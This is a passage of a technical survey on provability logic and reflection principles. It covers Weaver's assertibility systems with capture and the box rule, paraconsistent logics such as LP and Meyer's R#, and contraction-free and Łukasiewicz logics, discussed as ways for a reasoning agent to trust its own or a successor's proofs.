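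This argument uses only classical, two-valued logic. Pawlowski motivates T-BAT by saying that the principles of S4 would be inconsistent in arithmetic, so a theory of informal provability needs a non-classical logic. But T-BAT contains every classical tautology and modus ponens, and its four values only record whether φ, □φ and □¬φ are true. It avoids the contradiction by giving up necessitation, as Dean's and Alexander's proposals do. It also gives up one of the standard conditions on provability, which was part of Pawlowski and Urbaniak's complaint against earlier systems. CABAT, by contrast, keeps the step from any established φ to □φ and uses its third value to avoid the contradiction, leaving □λ → λ undecided.

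T-BAT's principle □¬φ → □¬□φ is more distinctive. Once ¬⊥ is provable, it makes ¬□⊥ provable too, so the agent can prove, in the sense of □, that it is consistent. If □ also covered ordinary arithmetic and every instance of distribution and introspection, the system would be inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem, the same argument that ruled out introspection for Feferman's predicate. In Alexander's system, by contrast, distribution and introspection are global axioms, so the agent knows them but can't know that it is consistent.

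## Assertibility in intuitionistic logic: Weaver's systems

Nik Weaver's systems keep necessitation and give up reflection, the reverse of T-BAT. In them every sentence φ implies □φ, which is much stronger than necessitation, but □φ → φ is missing even when φ is 0=1. Instead of the reflection schema, an agent that uses these systems accepts that everything it can prove has the property □, and Weaver changes what the agent may do once it has established □A. His □ is a predicate that applies to codes of sentences, including sentences that contain □, so λ is available from the start.

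### Capture without release

Weaver's □ stands for assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which in mathematics means a proof in the informal sense. Weaver's *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025) describes an assertible sentence as one that we are rationally compelled to affirm. The 2013 paper has these axioms for □:

- □(A ∨ B) ↔ □A ∨ □B
- □(A ∧ B) ↔ □A ∧ □B
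- ∃n □A(n) → □∃n A(n)
- □∀n A(n) ↔ ∀n □A(n)
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- A → □A

The last axiom is called capture. Its converse, □A → A, is called release and is the same as the reflection schema. The logic is intuitionistic, so one can't assume "A or not A" when A contains □. Excluded middle still holds for purely arithmetical sentences, because Weaver adds those instances as axioms.

Weaver's *The semantic conception of proof* (2011) gives the reasons for the axioms. It takes a proof to be text that compels anyone rational to accept its conclusion. We must be able to recognise a proof as a proof, so a proof of A also shows that A is provable, which justifies capture. A proof of A ∨ B is a proof of A or a proof of B. Distribution holds because a proof of A → B and a proof of A together give a proof of B.

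The axiom for "for all" needs more care, because Weaver denies that a procedure for producing a proof of each A(n) is itself a proof of ∀n A(n). For example, a program could take positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, calculate aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ, and print a verification that they differ. The program always succeeds because Fermat's last theorem is true, but nobody would call it a proof of the theorem. The step from ∀n □A(n) to □∀n A(n) is therefore legitimate only if one may join all the separate proofs into a single, possibly infinite proof, so □ covers justifications that no machine could write out.

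For any arithmetical A, the system has A ∨ ¬A, and applying capture to each half gives □A ∨ □¬A. So in this system no arithmetical sentence is absolutely undecidable, whereas Epistemic Arithmetic leaves the question open. Infinitely long proofs make this result less surprising, since such a proof can check every number in turn. Weaver also appeals to Michael Dummett's principle that if a statement is true, it must be possible in principle to know that it is. *On sequents of Σ formulas* (2017) takes its idea of assertibility from Weaver but adopts capture for Σ sentences rather than in general. Σ sentences are roughly those that a search would confirm if they were true.

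Weaver objects that accepting release means trusting every proof, including proofs that use release. Weaver's *Intuitionism and the liar paradox* (2010) compares this to a system PA*, which consists of PA and an axiom stating that PA* is consistent. Someone who trusts PA may add an axiom stating that PA is consistent, because it concerns only principles they already accept. The axiom of PA* also covers itself, so PA* is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

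The same paper offers a test for this kind of circularity: whether the argument for a principle would still work if the principle were wrong but people went on accepting proofs that used it. Distribution passes, because one could still combine two defective proofs to make a third. Release fails, because the argument for it is that proofs never establish falsehoods, and defective proofs might.

Weaver does not rule out a compelling proof of 0=1, though he agrees that the idea is outrageous. Our stock of axioms keeps growing, and nothing outside it guarantees that it will stay consistent.

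### What happens to λ

With capture, the system can refute λ.

1. λ ↔ ¬□λ (diagonal lemma)
2. λ → □λ (capture)
3. ¬λ (from 1 and 2, because λ implies both ¬□λ and □λ)
4. □¬λ (from 3, by capture)
5. □λ → □⊥ (from 4, by distribution)

Line 4 doesn't give ¬□λ, because without release the system can't rule out that λ and ¬λ are both assertible. Line 5 shows only that if λ is assertible, so is a contradiction. Proving ¬□λ would make the system inconsistent, since ¬□λ is equivalent to λ, which line 3 refutes. The system does prove ¬¬□λ, meaning that the assumption that λ isn't assertible leads to a contradiction. In classical logic this would amount to □λ, but in intuitionistic logic ¬¬φ doesn't imply φ.

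Release would turn this into an outright contradiction, since □λ → λ and ¬λ give ¬□λ, and therefore λ. Excluded middle would instead make □⊥ a theorem. It gives either □λ or ¬□λ. If □λ holds, □⊥ follows by line 5. If ¬□λ holds, λ follows, which contradicts line 3, and the contradiction again implies □⊥. Every sentence would then be assertible, and the agent would be in the position of Thomason's believer.

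Löb's theorem survives, and in a stronger form than in PA. Capture yields both necessitation and introspection, and distribution is an axiom, so Löb's axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, holds for □. Now suppose □φ → φ. Capture gives □(□φ → φ), Löb's axiom gives □φ, and φ follows from the supposition. The system therefore proves

(□φ → φ) → φ

*A new calculus for intuitionistic Strong Löb logic* (2023) calls this the Strong Löb axiom. *Proof Theory for Intuitionistic Strong Löb Logic* (2020) explains that this single axiom can replace both capture and Löb's axiom.

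Since φ trivially implies □φ → φ, the release instance for φ is equivalent to φ itself. An agent that uses Weaver's system therefore can't accept release for an open conjecture without accepting the conjecture. In PA, by contrast, the reflection instance for 0=1 is the consistency of PA, which one can safely add.

Logicians with no interest in assertibility have also studied this combination of principles. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) notes that capture doesn't trivialise intuitionistic GL. In *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018), Visser and Zoethout show that intuitionistic GL with capture is exactly the logic of certain formal provability predicates, and in one of their examples the predicate is ordinary provability. So capture alone doesn't separate assertibility from derivability in a fixed system. The axiom for "for all" does more to separate them,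 as the next result shows.

### Proving that every theorem is assertible

Let S be a theory in the language of arithmetic that includes PA and whose axioms a machine can list. Weaver builds a larger system S□ by adding the predicate □, the six axioms above, and induction for formulas that contain □. Call all of these the main axioms. S□ has one more, the jump axiom:

∀g (if g codes a main axiom, then □(g))

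Capture already gives □A for each main axiom A separately, but there are infinitely many main axioms, and the argument below needs a single statement that covers them all.

Weaver's Theorem 3.1 states that S□ proves

∀g (Prov(g) → □(g))

where Prov is provability in S□ itself. The proof, which S□ can carry out, is as follows.

1. Every main axiom is assertible, by the jump axiom.
2. The jump axiom is one particular sentence, so capture makes it assertible too.
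3. Weaver sets up the logic so that every line of a proof is a sentence and the only rule is modus ponens, possibly under "for all". Suppose □∀n A(n) and □∀n (A(n) → B(n)). Moving □ past the quantifier gives □A(n) and □(A(n) → B(n)) for every n. Distribution gives □B(n) for every n, and moving □ back gives □∀n B(n).
4. By induction on the length of the proof, every line is assertible.

This is the familiar argument for soundness with "assertible" in place of "true". The version with "true" couldn't be carried out in S□ for S□ itself, because it would need a truth predicate for the language of S□.

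S□ also proves □Con(S□), the statement that its own consistency is assertible. By the case split from the debate over selector proofs, S□ proves that, for every g, it can prove "g does not code a proof of 0=1". Theorem 3.1 turns "provable for every g" into "assertible for every g", and the axiom for "for all" combines these into one assertible statement. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent S□ doesn't prove Con(S□), so □ applies to more than S□ can prove.

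### When the base theory is sound

By Weaver's Theorem 3.2, if S is sound, meaning that its axioms are true of the natural numbers, then S□ does not prove any false arithmetical sentence A, nor does it prove □A, □□A, or A with any other number of boxes in front. So S□ does not prove that arithmetical falsehoods are assertible, which would leave the results above with little value.

The proof rejects sentences in stages, and once we reject a sentence we never take it back.

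1. At stage 0 we reject every false equation and no sentence of the form □A.
2. At each later stage we reject □A if we had rejected A by the stage before.
3. We reject A ∧ B if we reject either half, and A ∨ B if we reject both. "For all" and "there is" work in the same way.
4. We reject A → B if, at this stage or an earlier one, we have rejected B but not A.

We never reject an axiom, and modus ponens never leads from sentences we keep to one we reject, so we never reject a theorem. But we reject a false arithmetical sentence at stage 0, the same sentence with one box at stage 1, and so on.

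Let λ be the sentence ¬□λ, which is □λ → ⊥. At stage 0 we reject ⊥ but not □λ, so we reject λ. At stage 1 we therefore reject □λ. Both □λ and ¬□λ are now rejected, and so is their disjunction, which is why S□ can't prove excluded middle for □λ. We never reject ¬λ, because whenever we have rejected ⊥, we have also rejected λ.

The theorem requires more than consistency. Let S be PA + ¬Con(PA), the earlier example of a consistent system with a false axiom. S proves that PA proves 0=1. S□ proves everything PA proves, so it proves Prov(⌜0=1⌝), and Theorem 3.1 gives □(0=1). Since 0=1 implies every sentence, S□ proves □A for every A, although it is consistent.

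### The box rule

S□ still lacks □A → A, so machine M is no better off yet. Weaver therefore changes M's permissions as well as its logic, with the following box rule:

Whenever a sentence A licenses an action, □A licenses it too.

The rule can be applied to its own results, so M may also act given □□A. When the assistant M′ reports a proof of A, M gets □A from Theorem 3.1 and may act. The same rule and theorem solve the other puzzles, which Weaver, adapting Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, treats as problems of trust.

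In reflective trust, M has a short proof that A is provable, but the proof of A is too long to write out. Since Prov(⌜A⌝) implies □A, M can conclude □A from the short proof.

Reflectively coherent trust concerns a condition of the form "for every n, A(n)". Often there is nothing puzzling about being able to prove each instance and not the general statement. Let A(n) be "the first n decimal digits of π don't contain a hundred 9s in a row". Each instance is a finite calculation, and there may be no general reason why they all hold. The puzzle arises when M has proved that it can prove every instance. One might hope to design a system that always proves ∀n A(n) once it has proved ∀n Prov(⌜A(n)⌝), but no consistent system that includes PA can do this. If A(n) is "n does not code a proof of 0=1", the system would have to prove its own consistency. With the box rule M doesn't need the general statement.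 It can prove

∀n Prov(⌜A(n)⌝) → ∀n □A(n) → □∀n A(n)

and act on the last sentence.

Disjunctive trust is the case in which M has proved A ∨ Prov(⌜A⌝). In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), Weaver gives an example in which A is "the spaceship won't blow up". Suppose M can prove that the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and that a proof of its safety exists if the hypothesis is false. M doesn't know whether the hypothesis is true, but □A follows either way, by capture if it is true and by Theorem 3.1 if it is false, so M may build the ship.

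The simpler permission to act on Prov(⌜A⌝) failed here because A doesn't imply Prov(⌜A⌝), whereas A does imply □A. Weaver also considers a cruder remedy, which is to delete provability predicates and let M act on what remains. But PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0=1. Deleting the provability predicates turns this into the false statement "if PA is consistent, then 0=1". The box rule doesn't permit this step, because □A → □B doesn't imply □(A → B).

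So far M′ only proves theorems. For a chain of agents that act on their own, Weaver needs a further construction with nonstandard numbers.

### Release as a rule

Weaver's 2011 systems include release as a rule of inference, which allows A to be inferred if □A is a theorem. The rule doesn't apply to assumptions, so it doesn't produce the implication □A → A. In *The semantic conception of proof* he shows that the rule is consistent with a propositional system that contains sentences like λ and pairs of sentences about each other's provability. Weaver's *Reasoning about constructive concepts* (2011) uses capture and the release rule for a version of Russell's paradox in which R is the concept that applies to whatever provably doesn't fall under itself. The system refutes "R does not fall under R" and proves that if R does fall under R, then a contradiction is provable, but it doesn't prove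 a contradiction outright.

The corresponding rule for PA's own provability predicate adds no theorems, but the rule for assertibility does. S□ proves □Con(S□), so the rule yields Con(S□), which S□ can't prove without it. Adding the rule to S□ is still safe if S is sound, because whenever we reject A at one stage of rejection, we reject □A at the next. The rule therefore never leads from a sentence we keep to one we reject.

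If M′ finds a proof of A in S□, M can derive □A and use the rule to infer A, which gives M more than permission to act.

The difficulty returns when M′ uses the rule too. If the enlarged system could still prove that each of its theorems is assertible, it would prove, as S□ does, that its own consistency is assertible. The rule would then let it prove its consistency outright, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. It can prove only that if A has a proof using the rule k times, then A holds with k + 1 boxes in front. Weaver left the rule out in 2013 for this reason. If M knows a specific limit on how many times M′ used the rule, such as five, it can derive A with six boxes and remove them one at a time. If M knows only that some proof exists, it has no particular number of boxes to remove, so it cannot trust all proofs at once.

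Weaver has also become less confident in the rule. In 2011 he thought we could affirm it but not the implication. In *Truth and meaningfulness* he allows the rule only in special settings, because adopting it as a general principle means assuming that every compelling proof of □A supplies a proof of A. If people then use the rule in proofs they regard as compelling, the same circularity arises as before.

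### Adding truth and meaningfulness

M would not need □ if it had a truth predicate for its own language and could prove that its theorems are true. Weaver's recent work adds such a predicate, but only for meaningful sentences. Weaver restricts it because, if φ has no meaning, "φ is true if and only if φ" does not explain what it is for φ to be true, and sentences that refer to their own truth may have no meaning.

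Weaver's *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025) presents ATM, a system with predicates for all three notions but no quantifiers or arithmetic. Tr(φ) stands for "φ is true" and Mean(φ) for "φ is meaningful". The main principles are as follows.

- A compound sentence is meaningful if and only if its parts are.
- Every assertible sentence is meaningful.
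- Mean(φ) → □(φ ↔ Tr(φ)). If φ is meaningful, the usual equivalence for truth is assertible.
- ¬Mean(φ) → □¬Tr(φ). If φ is meaningless, it is assertible that φ isn't true.
- Mean(φ) → □(φ → □φ), which is capture for meaningful sentences.
- Every grounded sentence is meaningful. Claims about assertibility and meaningfulness are always grounded, and a claim that φ is true is grounded if φ is.

ATM also has release as a rule, but Weaver uses it only to simplify the presentation, and a few narrower rules could replace it.

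The ordinary liar sentence τ is the sentence ¬Tr(τ). If τ is meaningful, then it is assertible that τ is equivalent to Tr(τ), and so to its own negation, which makes ⊥ assertible. If τ isn't meaningful, it is assertible that τ isn't true. But that is τ itself, so τ is assertible and therefore meaningful, a contradiction. ATM therefore proves Mean(τ) → □⊥ and ¬¬Mean(τ). Weaver calls a sentence like Mean(τ) anomalous because its negation leads to a contradiction, but if it holds, then 0=1 is assertible. He concludes that we can't sensibly ask whether τ is true until we have settled whether it is meaningful, which we never do.

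For λ the results are the same as before, □λ → □⊥ and ¬¬□λ, so □λ is anomalous as well. Now suppose that 0=1 is not assertible. By the first result λ isn't assertible either, which contradicts the second. So ATM proves

¬¬□(0=1)

or, as Weaver puts it, 0=1 is "not not assertible". The result isn't a side effect of adding truth. S□ proves it too, by putting ⊥ for φ in the Strong Löb axiom, and Weaver had already derived it in 2011 from a sentence that asserts that its own negation is provable.

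Weaver reads the formula as "we cannot rule out the possibility that ⊥ is assertible". That seems too mild, because the agent has a proof that ruling it out is contradictory, whereas an agent merely unable to rule it out would have no proof either way.

A more elaborate version of the argument that rejects sentences in stages shows that ATM is consistent. Each of its theorems is grounded, and provably meaningful, assertible and true. But Tr doesn't let M get from □A to A. For an arithmetical sentence A, M can infer A from Tr(A) and Tr(A) from A, so adding □A → Tr(A) as an axiom would be equivalent to adding release, □A → A.

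### Acting on □A without A

An obvious objection is that M needed to know that the ship won't blow up, but learns only that this is assertible. Weaver grants this in his interview with MIRI, where he says that the agent still can't infer A and that the box rule only makes □A good enough to act on.

This limitation is less serious than it seems, because M can keep reasoning inside the box. If M has □A and knows that A implies B, capture and distribution give □B, which licenses whatever B licenses. The release rule reduces the limitation further for proofs that use it a known number of times. The box rule has M act on □A as it would on A, but M can't justify this by proving release. With or without the release rule, M can't prove in general that A holds when it acts on □A.

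The second objection is more serious. As Weaver remarks, one can turn any model of S into a model of S□ by letting □ apply to everything. All six axioms and the jump axiom are then true, because each either requires further sentences to be assertible or holds automatically when they all are. So nothing in S□ rules out a reading of □ on which the box rule permits every action. It also follows that S□ proves no arithmetical sentence that S doesn't. Epistemic Arithmetic has a trivial reading too, but there □φ just means φ, so an agent that acted on □φ would still be acting on a truth.

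Adding ¬□⊥ as an axiom would exclude the bad reading, but it would also make the system inconsistent, because S□ refutes ¬□⊥. The only protection is Theorem 3.2, which concerns what S□ can prove, not what □ might mean. That is enough for a designer who is confident that S is sound, because M acts only on what it has proved. When A is an arithmetical sentence, M will never act on □A unless A is true.

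M can't prove the theorem's conclusion for itself, because that conclusion implies that S□ is consistent. M can prove that the consistency of S□ is assertible, and under the box rule it may act on that. But an agent whose base theory was PA + ¬Con(PA) could also prove that the consistency of its own system is assertible, and that every other statement is too.

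## Paraconsistent and contraction-free logics

An agent that uses Weaver's box rule may act on □A without establishing A. If it needs to establish A itself, and also needs necessitation and a predicate that allows self-reference, its logic has to change more deeply. Paraconsistent logics tolerate the contradiction between □λ and ¬□λ, while contraction-free logics prevent it by limiting how often an argument may use an assumption.

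### Two uses of one assumption

Löb's proof has the form of Curry's paradox, and both rely on using the same assumption more than once. *Two flavors of Curry's paradox* (Beall and Murzi, 2011) starts from a sentence γ equivalent to γ → ⊥, omitting the truth predicate for simplicity.

1. γ (assumption)
2. γ → ⊥ (from 1, by the equivalence)
3. ⊥ (from 1 and 2)
4. γ → ⊥ (from 1 to 3, ending the assumption)
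5. γ (from 4, by the equivalence)
6. ⊥ (from 4 and 5)

Line 3 depends on γ twice, once directly and once through line 2, but γ appears only once in line 4. Two principles allow this. Operational contraction is a law for the conditional that allows the step from A → (A → B) to A → B. Structural contraction is a rule about arguments, by which whatever follows from two copies of a premise also follows from one.

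The same pattern gives a version of Montague's theorem that doesn't use negation. For any sentence φ, let κ be equivalent to □κ → φ. Reflection gives □κ → κ, and therefore □κ → (□κ → φ). By contraction this becomes □κ → φ, which is equivalent to κ. Necessitation then gives □κ, and φ follows. So changing the laws of negation isn't enough, because reflection and necessitation prove every sentence without first deriving a contradiction. Intuitionistic logic doesn't block this derivation because it keeps contraction, which is why Weaver's systems have to give up release.

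Without contraction, Montague's proof stops at □λ → (□λ → ⊥). Two copies of □λ give a contradiction, but one may not. Löb's proof stops at □ψ → (□ψ → □φ), which the supposition □φ → φ turns into □ψ → (□ψ → φ). Since ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ, this is equivalent to □ψ → ψ. So the argument only derives reflection for ψ from reflection for φ. Choosing ψ to be equivalent to □ψ → (□ψ → φ) instead doesn't help, because the proof then needs three copies of □ψ and the sentence has only two.

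### True and false at once

In Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox (LP), a sentence can be true only (t), false only (f) or both (b). One may assert a sentence if it is t or b. The values are ordered f < b < t. A conjunction takes the lower of its parts' values, and a disjunction takes the higher. The material conditional A ⊃ B is short for ¬A ∨ B.

| A | ¬A | A ⊃ B, if B = t | A ⊃ B, if B = b | A ⊃ B, if B = f |
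|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | f | t | b | f |
| b | b | t | b | b |
| f | t | t | t | t |

If A is b and B is f, then A ∧ ¬A is also b, so a contradiction doesn't imply everything. But in the same case A and A ⊃ B are both assertible and B is not, so modus ponens fails for the material conditional.

Suppose an agent may infer φ from □φ, and may infer λ and ¬□λ from each other. Excluded middle holds in LP, so either □λ or ¬□λ holds. In the first case λ follows, and then ¬□λ. So ¬□λ holds either way, which gives λ, and necessitation gives □λ. The agent therefore accepts both □λ and ¬□λ, but in LP this contradiction does not entail every sentence.

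Priest thinks informal mathematics is actually in this situation. Weber (2021), in *Relevant Arithmetic and Mathematical Pluralism*, reports Priest's argument that "naive" arithmetic proves its own soundness by a simple induction on proofs, and that an informal proof of A is also a proof that A is provable. These two claims give reflection and necessitation, so informal mathematics proves a contradiction. Weaver considers much the same soundness argument and rejects it as circular, but Priest accepts it and the resulting contradiction.

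But this conclusion can be resisted. The induction relies on a notion of truth that covers informal proofs in general, including this one, and Halbach's complaint about forgotten assumptions applies here. Someone who accepts the induction can still follow Dean in denying that every result proved using it is provable in the same sense.

### Meyer's relevant arithmetic

Robert Meyer had a more modest aim in the 1970s. He hoped arithmetic was consistent, but wanted a logic that would limit the damage if a contradiction turned up. His system R# combines Peano's axioms with the relevant logic R, whose conditional → requires some connection between its two halves. Neither A → (B → A) nor (A ∧ ¬A) → B is a law of R.

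Meyer (2021), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, shows that R# doesn't prove 0=1. The proof interprets R# in a world with only two numbers, 0 and 1, where the successor of 1 is 0. The equations 0=0 and 1=1 are b, and 0=1 and 1=0 are f. "Not", "and" and "or" work as in LP. For →, the interpretation borrows the conditional of a three-valued logic called RM3:

| A → B | B = t | B = b | B = f |
|---|---|---|---|
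| A = t | t | f | f |
| A = b | t | b | f |
| A = f | t | t | t |

All the axioms are t or b, including the axiom that 0 is not a successor. In this world 0 is the successor of 1, but 0=0 is false as well as true, so the negation of 0=0 is assertible. The rules never lead from assertible sentences to one that is f, so 0=1, which is f, is not a theorem.

Using more than two numbers, Meyer can rule out any other false equation between particular numbers. He claims that the argument is elementary enough for R# to carry out about itself, and that this "repeals" Gödel's second theorem. If R# can do this, it can establish that any such equation it proves is correct, whereas PA can't even show that it doesn't prove 0=1. However, machine M doesn't need reflection for these equations, because it can check them by calculating both sides.

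Meyer's result is also weaker than consistency in the usual sense. It shows that R# is non-trivial, meaning that some sentence is not a theorem, but not that R# never proves both A and ¬A. The two properties are equivalent in PA but not in R#, and the two-number interpretation can't even rule out a proof of ¬(0=0), since it assigns that sentence the value b. *Kurt Gödel and the Consistency of R##* (1996) proves freedom from contradiction using a stronger system with an infinitary rule, and Meyer concedes that this part of the proof is no longer elementary.

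Meyer had also hoped that R# would contain all of PA, which would have made his result a new consistency proof for PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* reports that R# does not contain all of PA. The obstacle is again that R# lacks modus ponens for the material conditional.

According to Weber, a pluralist regards R# as one more legitimate arithmetic, which leaves Gödel's theorem about PA untouched, while a monist has to ask which system is the right formalisation of arithmetic. Weber notes that on either view we are no closer to a proof that everything R# proves is true. The full schema □φ → φ can't just be added. R keeps contraction, so the schema and necessitation would together give 0=1 by way of κ.

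### An arithmetic that contains its own reflection schema

If we state the schema with LP's material conditional instead, Meyer's two numbers provide an arithmetic that contains every instance of it. Let T be the set of sentences in the language of PA that are t or b in this world. We can think of 0 as standing for the even numbers and 1 for the odd numbers. Under the rule Vermeir gives for such models, an equation is true if some number in the group on its left side equals some number in the group on its right, and false if some number in the left group differs from some number in the right. Every sentence that is true of the natural numbers then remains true, though it may also be false, so T includes all the theorems of PA.

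A machine can decide which sentences are in T, since it has only two numbers to check. We can therefore take them all as axioms and write an ordinary arithmetical formula Prov for provability in T. Every instance of Prov(⌜φ⌝) ⊃ φ is in T, for one of two reasons:

- If φ is in T, the second half of the implication is assertible.
- If φ is not in T, then ¬Prov(⌜φ⌝) is true of the natural numbers, so it is in T, and it makes the implication assertible.

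Necessitation holds too, since Prov(⌜φ⌝) is true whenever φ is in T. Löb's theorem fails, because 0=1 is not in T. If λ weren't in T, it would be unprovable and therefore true, which would put it in T. So T proves λ. But then λ is false of the natural numbers, so T also proves ¬λ.

This satisfies the schema as worded, but it would be almost useless to M. T contains 0=2, and Gödel's coding gives every sentence an even code number, so all code numbers are the same number here. Since Prov(⌜0=0⌝) is in T, Prov(⌜0=1⌝) is too. M would have □(0=1) and □(0=1) ⊃ 0=1 but could not infer 0=1 from them. That is fortunate in this case, but M needs the same step when it has good reason to believe A, so a usable schema needs a conditional that allows modus ponens.

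### A paraconsistent agent

An unfinished proposal on the Alignment Forum, *paraconsistent tiling agents very early draft*, applies LP to agents that build other agents. It claims that PA⋆, an arithmetic that uses LP, proves the reflection schema for its own provability predicate. A commenter points out that the intended applications need the uniform version, ∀x(□⌜φ(x)⌝ → φ(x)), in which the numeral for x replaces the variable inside the box.

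Another reader asked which step of Löb's proof fails in PA⋆. The draft's author answered that Löb's theorem must fail somewhere, because the schema holds and the logic is non-trivial. The author suggested that A ∧ (A → B) → B might not be a law, noted that any conditional with contraction would be subject to Curry's paradox, and thought that RM3's conditional would support the schema.

But RM3's conditional has contraction. In the table above, A → B is f only when A is t or b, and in those rows A → (A → B) is f too. The conditional also allows modus ponens, so κ makes every sentence a theorem. The table also shows the problem for truth, because γ and γ → ⊥ never have the same value. If γ is t or b, γ → ⊥ is f, and if γ is f, γ → ⊥ is t. The author describes the conditional of a variant called LP⊃ as equally expressive. If so, one can construct the same sentence there.

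PA⋆ can have the schema with LP's material conditional, but it then lacks modus ponens. With RM3's conditional it proves everything, so an agent that acts on its proofs would regard every action as good.

The discussion also covers what the agent should do with contradictory advice. It carries out an action a once it proves a → G, where G is its goal, but it might also prove a → ¬G. The draft suggests that the agent could respond on realising the contradiction, and a commenter objects that nothing in the formalism does any realising. The commenter's alternative is to let the agent act only if it proves

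(a → G) ∧ ¬(a → ¬G)

while warning that this tries to express "a consistently achieves G", which is probably hard to do in a paraconsistent logic. The author replies that the condition merely requires a to imply that G is true only, which is one of LP's values, and that the schema still lets a parent prove the condition whenever its child can. The author then goes further and calls the condition a requirement, since otherwise agents would do things that they can prove will not achieve G.

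The commenter's worry was justified, because the agent can satisfy the formula and still prove that the action leads to failure. This can happen when a → ¬G is b, since its negation is then b too. To rule this out, the agent would have to establish that a → ¬G is false only, but adding a predicate for "false only" brings back the paradox, through a sentence stating that it is itself false only.

Another commenter asks whether a proof in PA⋆ guarantees truth for any class of sentences, noting that the procrastination paradox rules out a guarantee for all sentences. Non-triviality alone doesn't guarantee even that provable equations are true, as the two-number arithmetic shows.

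### Validity without contraction

Priest, Hartry Field and others have developed conditionals that allow modus ponens but not contraction. These avoid Curry's paradox for truth. Beall and Murzi ask whether such a theory can also describe which arguments are valid. Let Val(A, B) mean that the argument from A to B is valid. They propose two principles:

- If B follows from A, then Val(A, B) is a theorem.
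- From A and Val(A, B), one may infer B.

The first is necessitation for arguments, and the second is reflection for arguments, stated as a rule that also applies to assumptions. Let π be equivalent to Val(π, ⊥). Assume π. Then Val(π, ⊥) holds, and the second principle, applied to it and π, gives ⊥. So ⊥ follows from π, and the first principle gives Val(π, ⊥). By the equivalence, π holds, and therefore so does ⊥. The paradox doesn't need a conditional, so weakening the conditional doesn't block it. Dropping structural contraction does, because the argument uses the assumption π twice.

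A related result is more awkward for an agent that wants to trust its own reasoning. One would expect valid arguments to preserve truth:

Val(A, B) → (A → B)

The claim that valid arguments preserve truth is a reflection principle for logic. Since modus ponens is valid, the principle implies A ∧ (A → B) → B. If γ is equivalent to γ → ⊥, substituting γ for A and ⊥ for B gives a formula that reduces to γ → ⊥. This gives γ, and then ⊥ by modus ponens. A theory that relies only on a weaker conditional therefore can't accept that its own valid arguments preserve truth in this sense. Beall and Field have both argued that it doesn't need to, because they don't use truth to explain validity.

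Beall and Murzi don't endorse giving up structural contraction, but they think it is the most natural response for these theorists. Field argues in *Disarming a Paradox of Validity* that it is unnecessary. He had earlier suggested treating π like a Gödel sentence, a proposal that Beall and Murzi discuss. If Val(A, B) is read as "PA together with A proves B", then π is equivalent to the statement that PA refutes π. On this reading, π is false, but PA can't refute it. The first principle holds and the second fails, just as necessitation holds for Prov and reflection fails.

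*On Adding a Validity Predicate to PA* (2011) reads Val(A, B) more narrowly, as derivability of B from A by logic alone, and interprets the resulting theory in PA. The second principle holds because PA proves reflection for pure logic. The first principle covers only purely logical derivations, which excludes the derivation of ⊥ from π because it uses the arithmetical equivalence that defines π. This is the same remedy as restricting necessitation, and it keeps contraction.

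Beall and Murzi admit that dropping structural contraction may seem to defy belief, because if A is true in a situation, it shouldn't matter how often one uses it. They answer that one can think of premises as resources, so that two copies of A provide more than one copy does. That may be reasonable for some premises, but it fits provability badly. The premise □λ means that a proof of λ exists, and consulting a proof doesn't use it up.

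### Degrees of truth

Łukasiewicz logic is the best-known contraction-free logic in this literature. Its truth values are numbers from 0 to 1, and only 1 is designated. The value of ¬A is 1 minus the value of A. The value of A → B is 1 if B is at least as true as A, and otherwise 1 minus the difference between their values. If A is ½ and B is 0, then A → B is ½ but A → (A → B) is 1, so contraction fails.

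If we add a predicate □ to arithmetic and give □φ the same value as φ, then □ is a truth predicate and λ has the value ½. Bacon (2011), in *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency*, explains why a finite number of values isn't enough. With three values, we can still reduce three copies of an assumption to two, though not two to one. A Curry sentence with two copies then makes every sentence a theorem. Shaw-Kwei showed in 1954 that longer Curry sentences do the same for any finite number of values.

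With infinitely many values, the truth predicate is consistent, a result Bacon credits to *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic* by Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson. But *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz’s Infinitely Valued Logic* (Restall 1995) showed that the resulting theory is ω-inconsistent. Bacon derives this from a sentence γ equivalent to "for some n, n copies of γ imply ⊥". If γ has value 1 − d for some d > 0, then n copies imply ⊥ to degree nd, up to a maximum of 1, so for large enough n this degree is 1 and γ is fully true. If γ is fully true, no number of copies implies ⊥ to any degree, so γ is fully false. γ therefore has no consistent value when n ranges over only the ordinary numbers. The theory proves γ, and so proves that n copies of γ imply ⊥ for some n, although for each particular n that claim leads to ⊥.

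These results are about truth, but the ω-inconsistency carries over to any predicate □ with reflection and necessitation. We add a formula Q(n, x), where Q(1, x) is □x → ⊥ and Q(n+1, x) is □x → Q(n, x). Let γ now be equivalent to ∃n Q(n, ⌜γ⌝).

1. □γ → ∃n Q(n, ⌜γ⌝) (reflection and the equivalence)
2. ∃n (□γ → Q(n, ⌜γ⌝)) (from 1, by a rule of Łukasiewicz logic)
3. ∃n Q(n+1, ⌜γ⌝) (from 2, by the definition of Q)
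4. γ (from 3)
5. □γ (from 4, by necessitation)

By line 5, each of Q(1, ⌜γ⌝), Q(2, ⌜γ⌝) and so on leads to ⊥, yet by line 3 one of them holds. An agent with this logic could prove that some step of a plan succeeds and also refute the claim for every particular step. Bacon attributes this problem to the rule used in line 2. He describes two fairly strong logics without that rule, but leaves open whether either can support a truth predicate over the ordinary numbers.

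The consistency result doesn't carry over to arithmetical provability. Restall also proved that Peano arithmetic in Łukasiewicz logic collapses into classical PA. Contraction therefore holds for every arithmetical sentence, including those of the form Prov(⌜φ⌝), and Montague's proof applies to Prov unchanged. As in Epistemic Arithmetic, M has reflection for □ but no general way to get from Prov(⌜A⌝) to □A.

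The table gives the verdict for each family. "New □" means a predicate added to arithmetic, and "Prov" means arithmetical provability in the system itself.

| Logic | Reflection | Necessitation | Löb's theorem | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP with ⊃, for Prov in the two-number arithmetic | every instance, but no modus ponens | holds | fails | provable and refutable |
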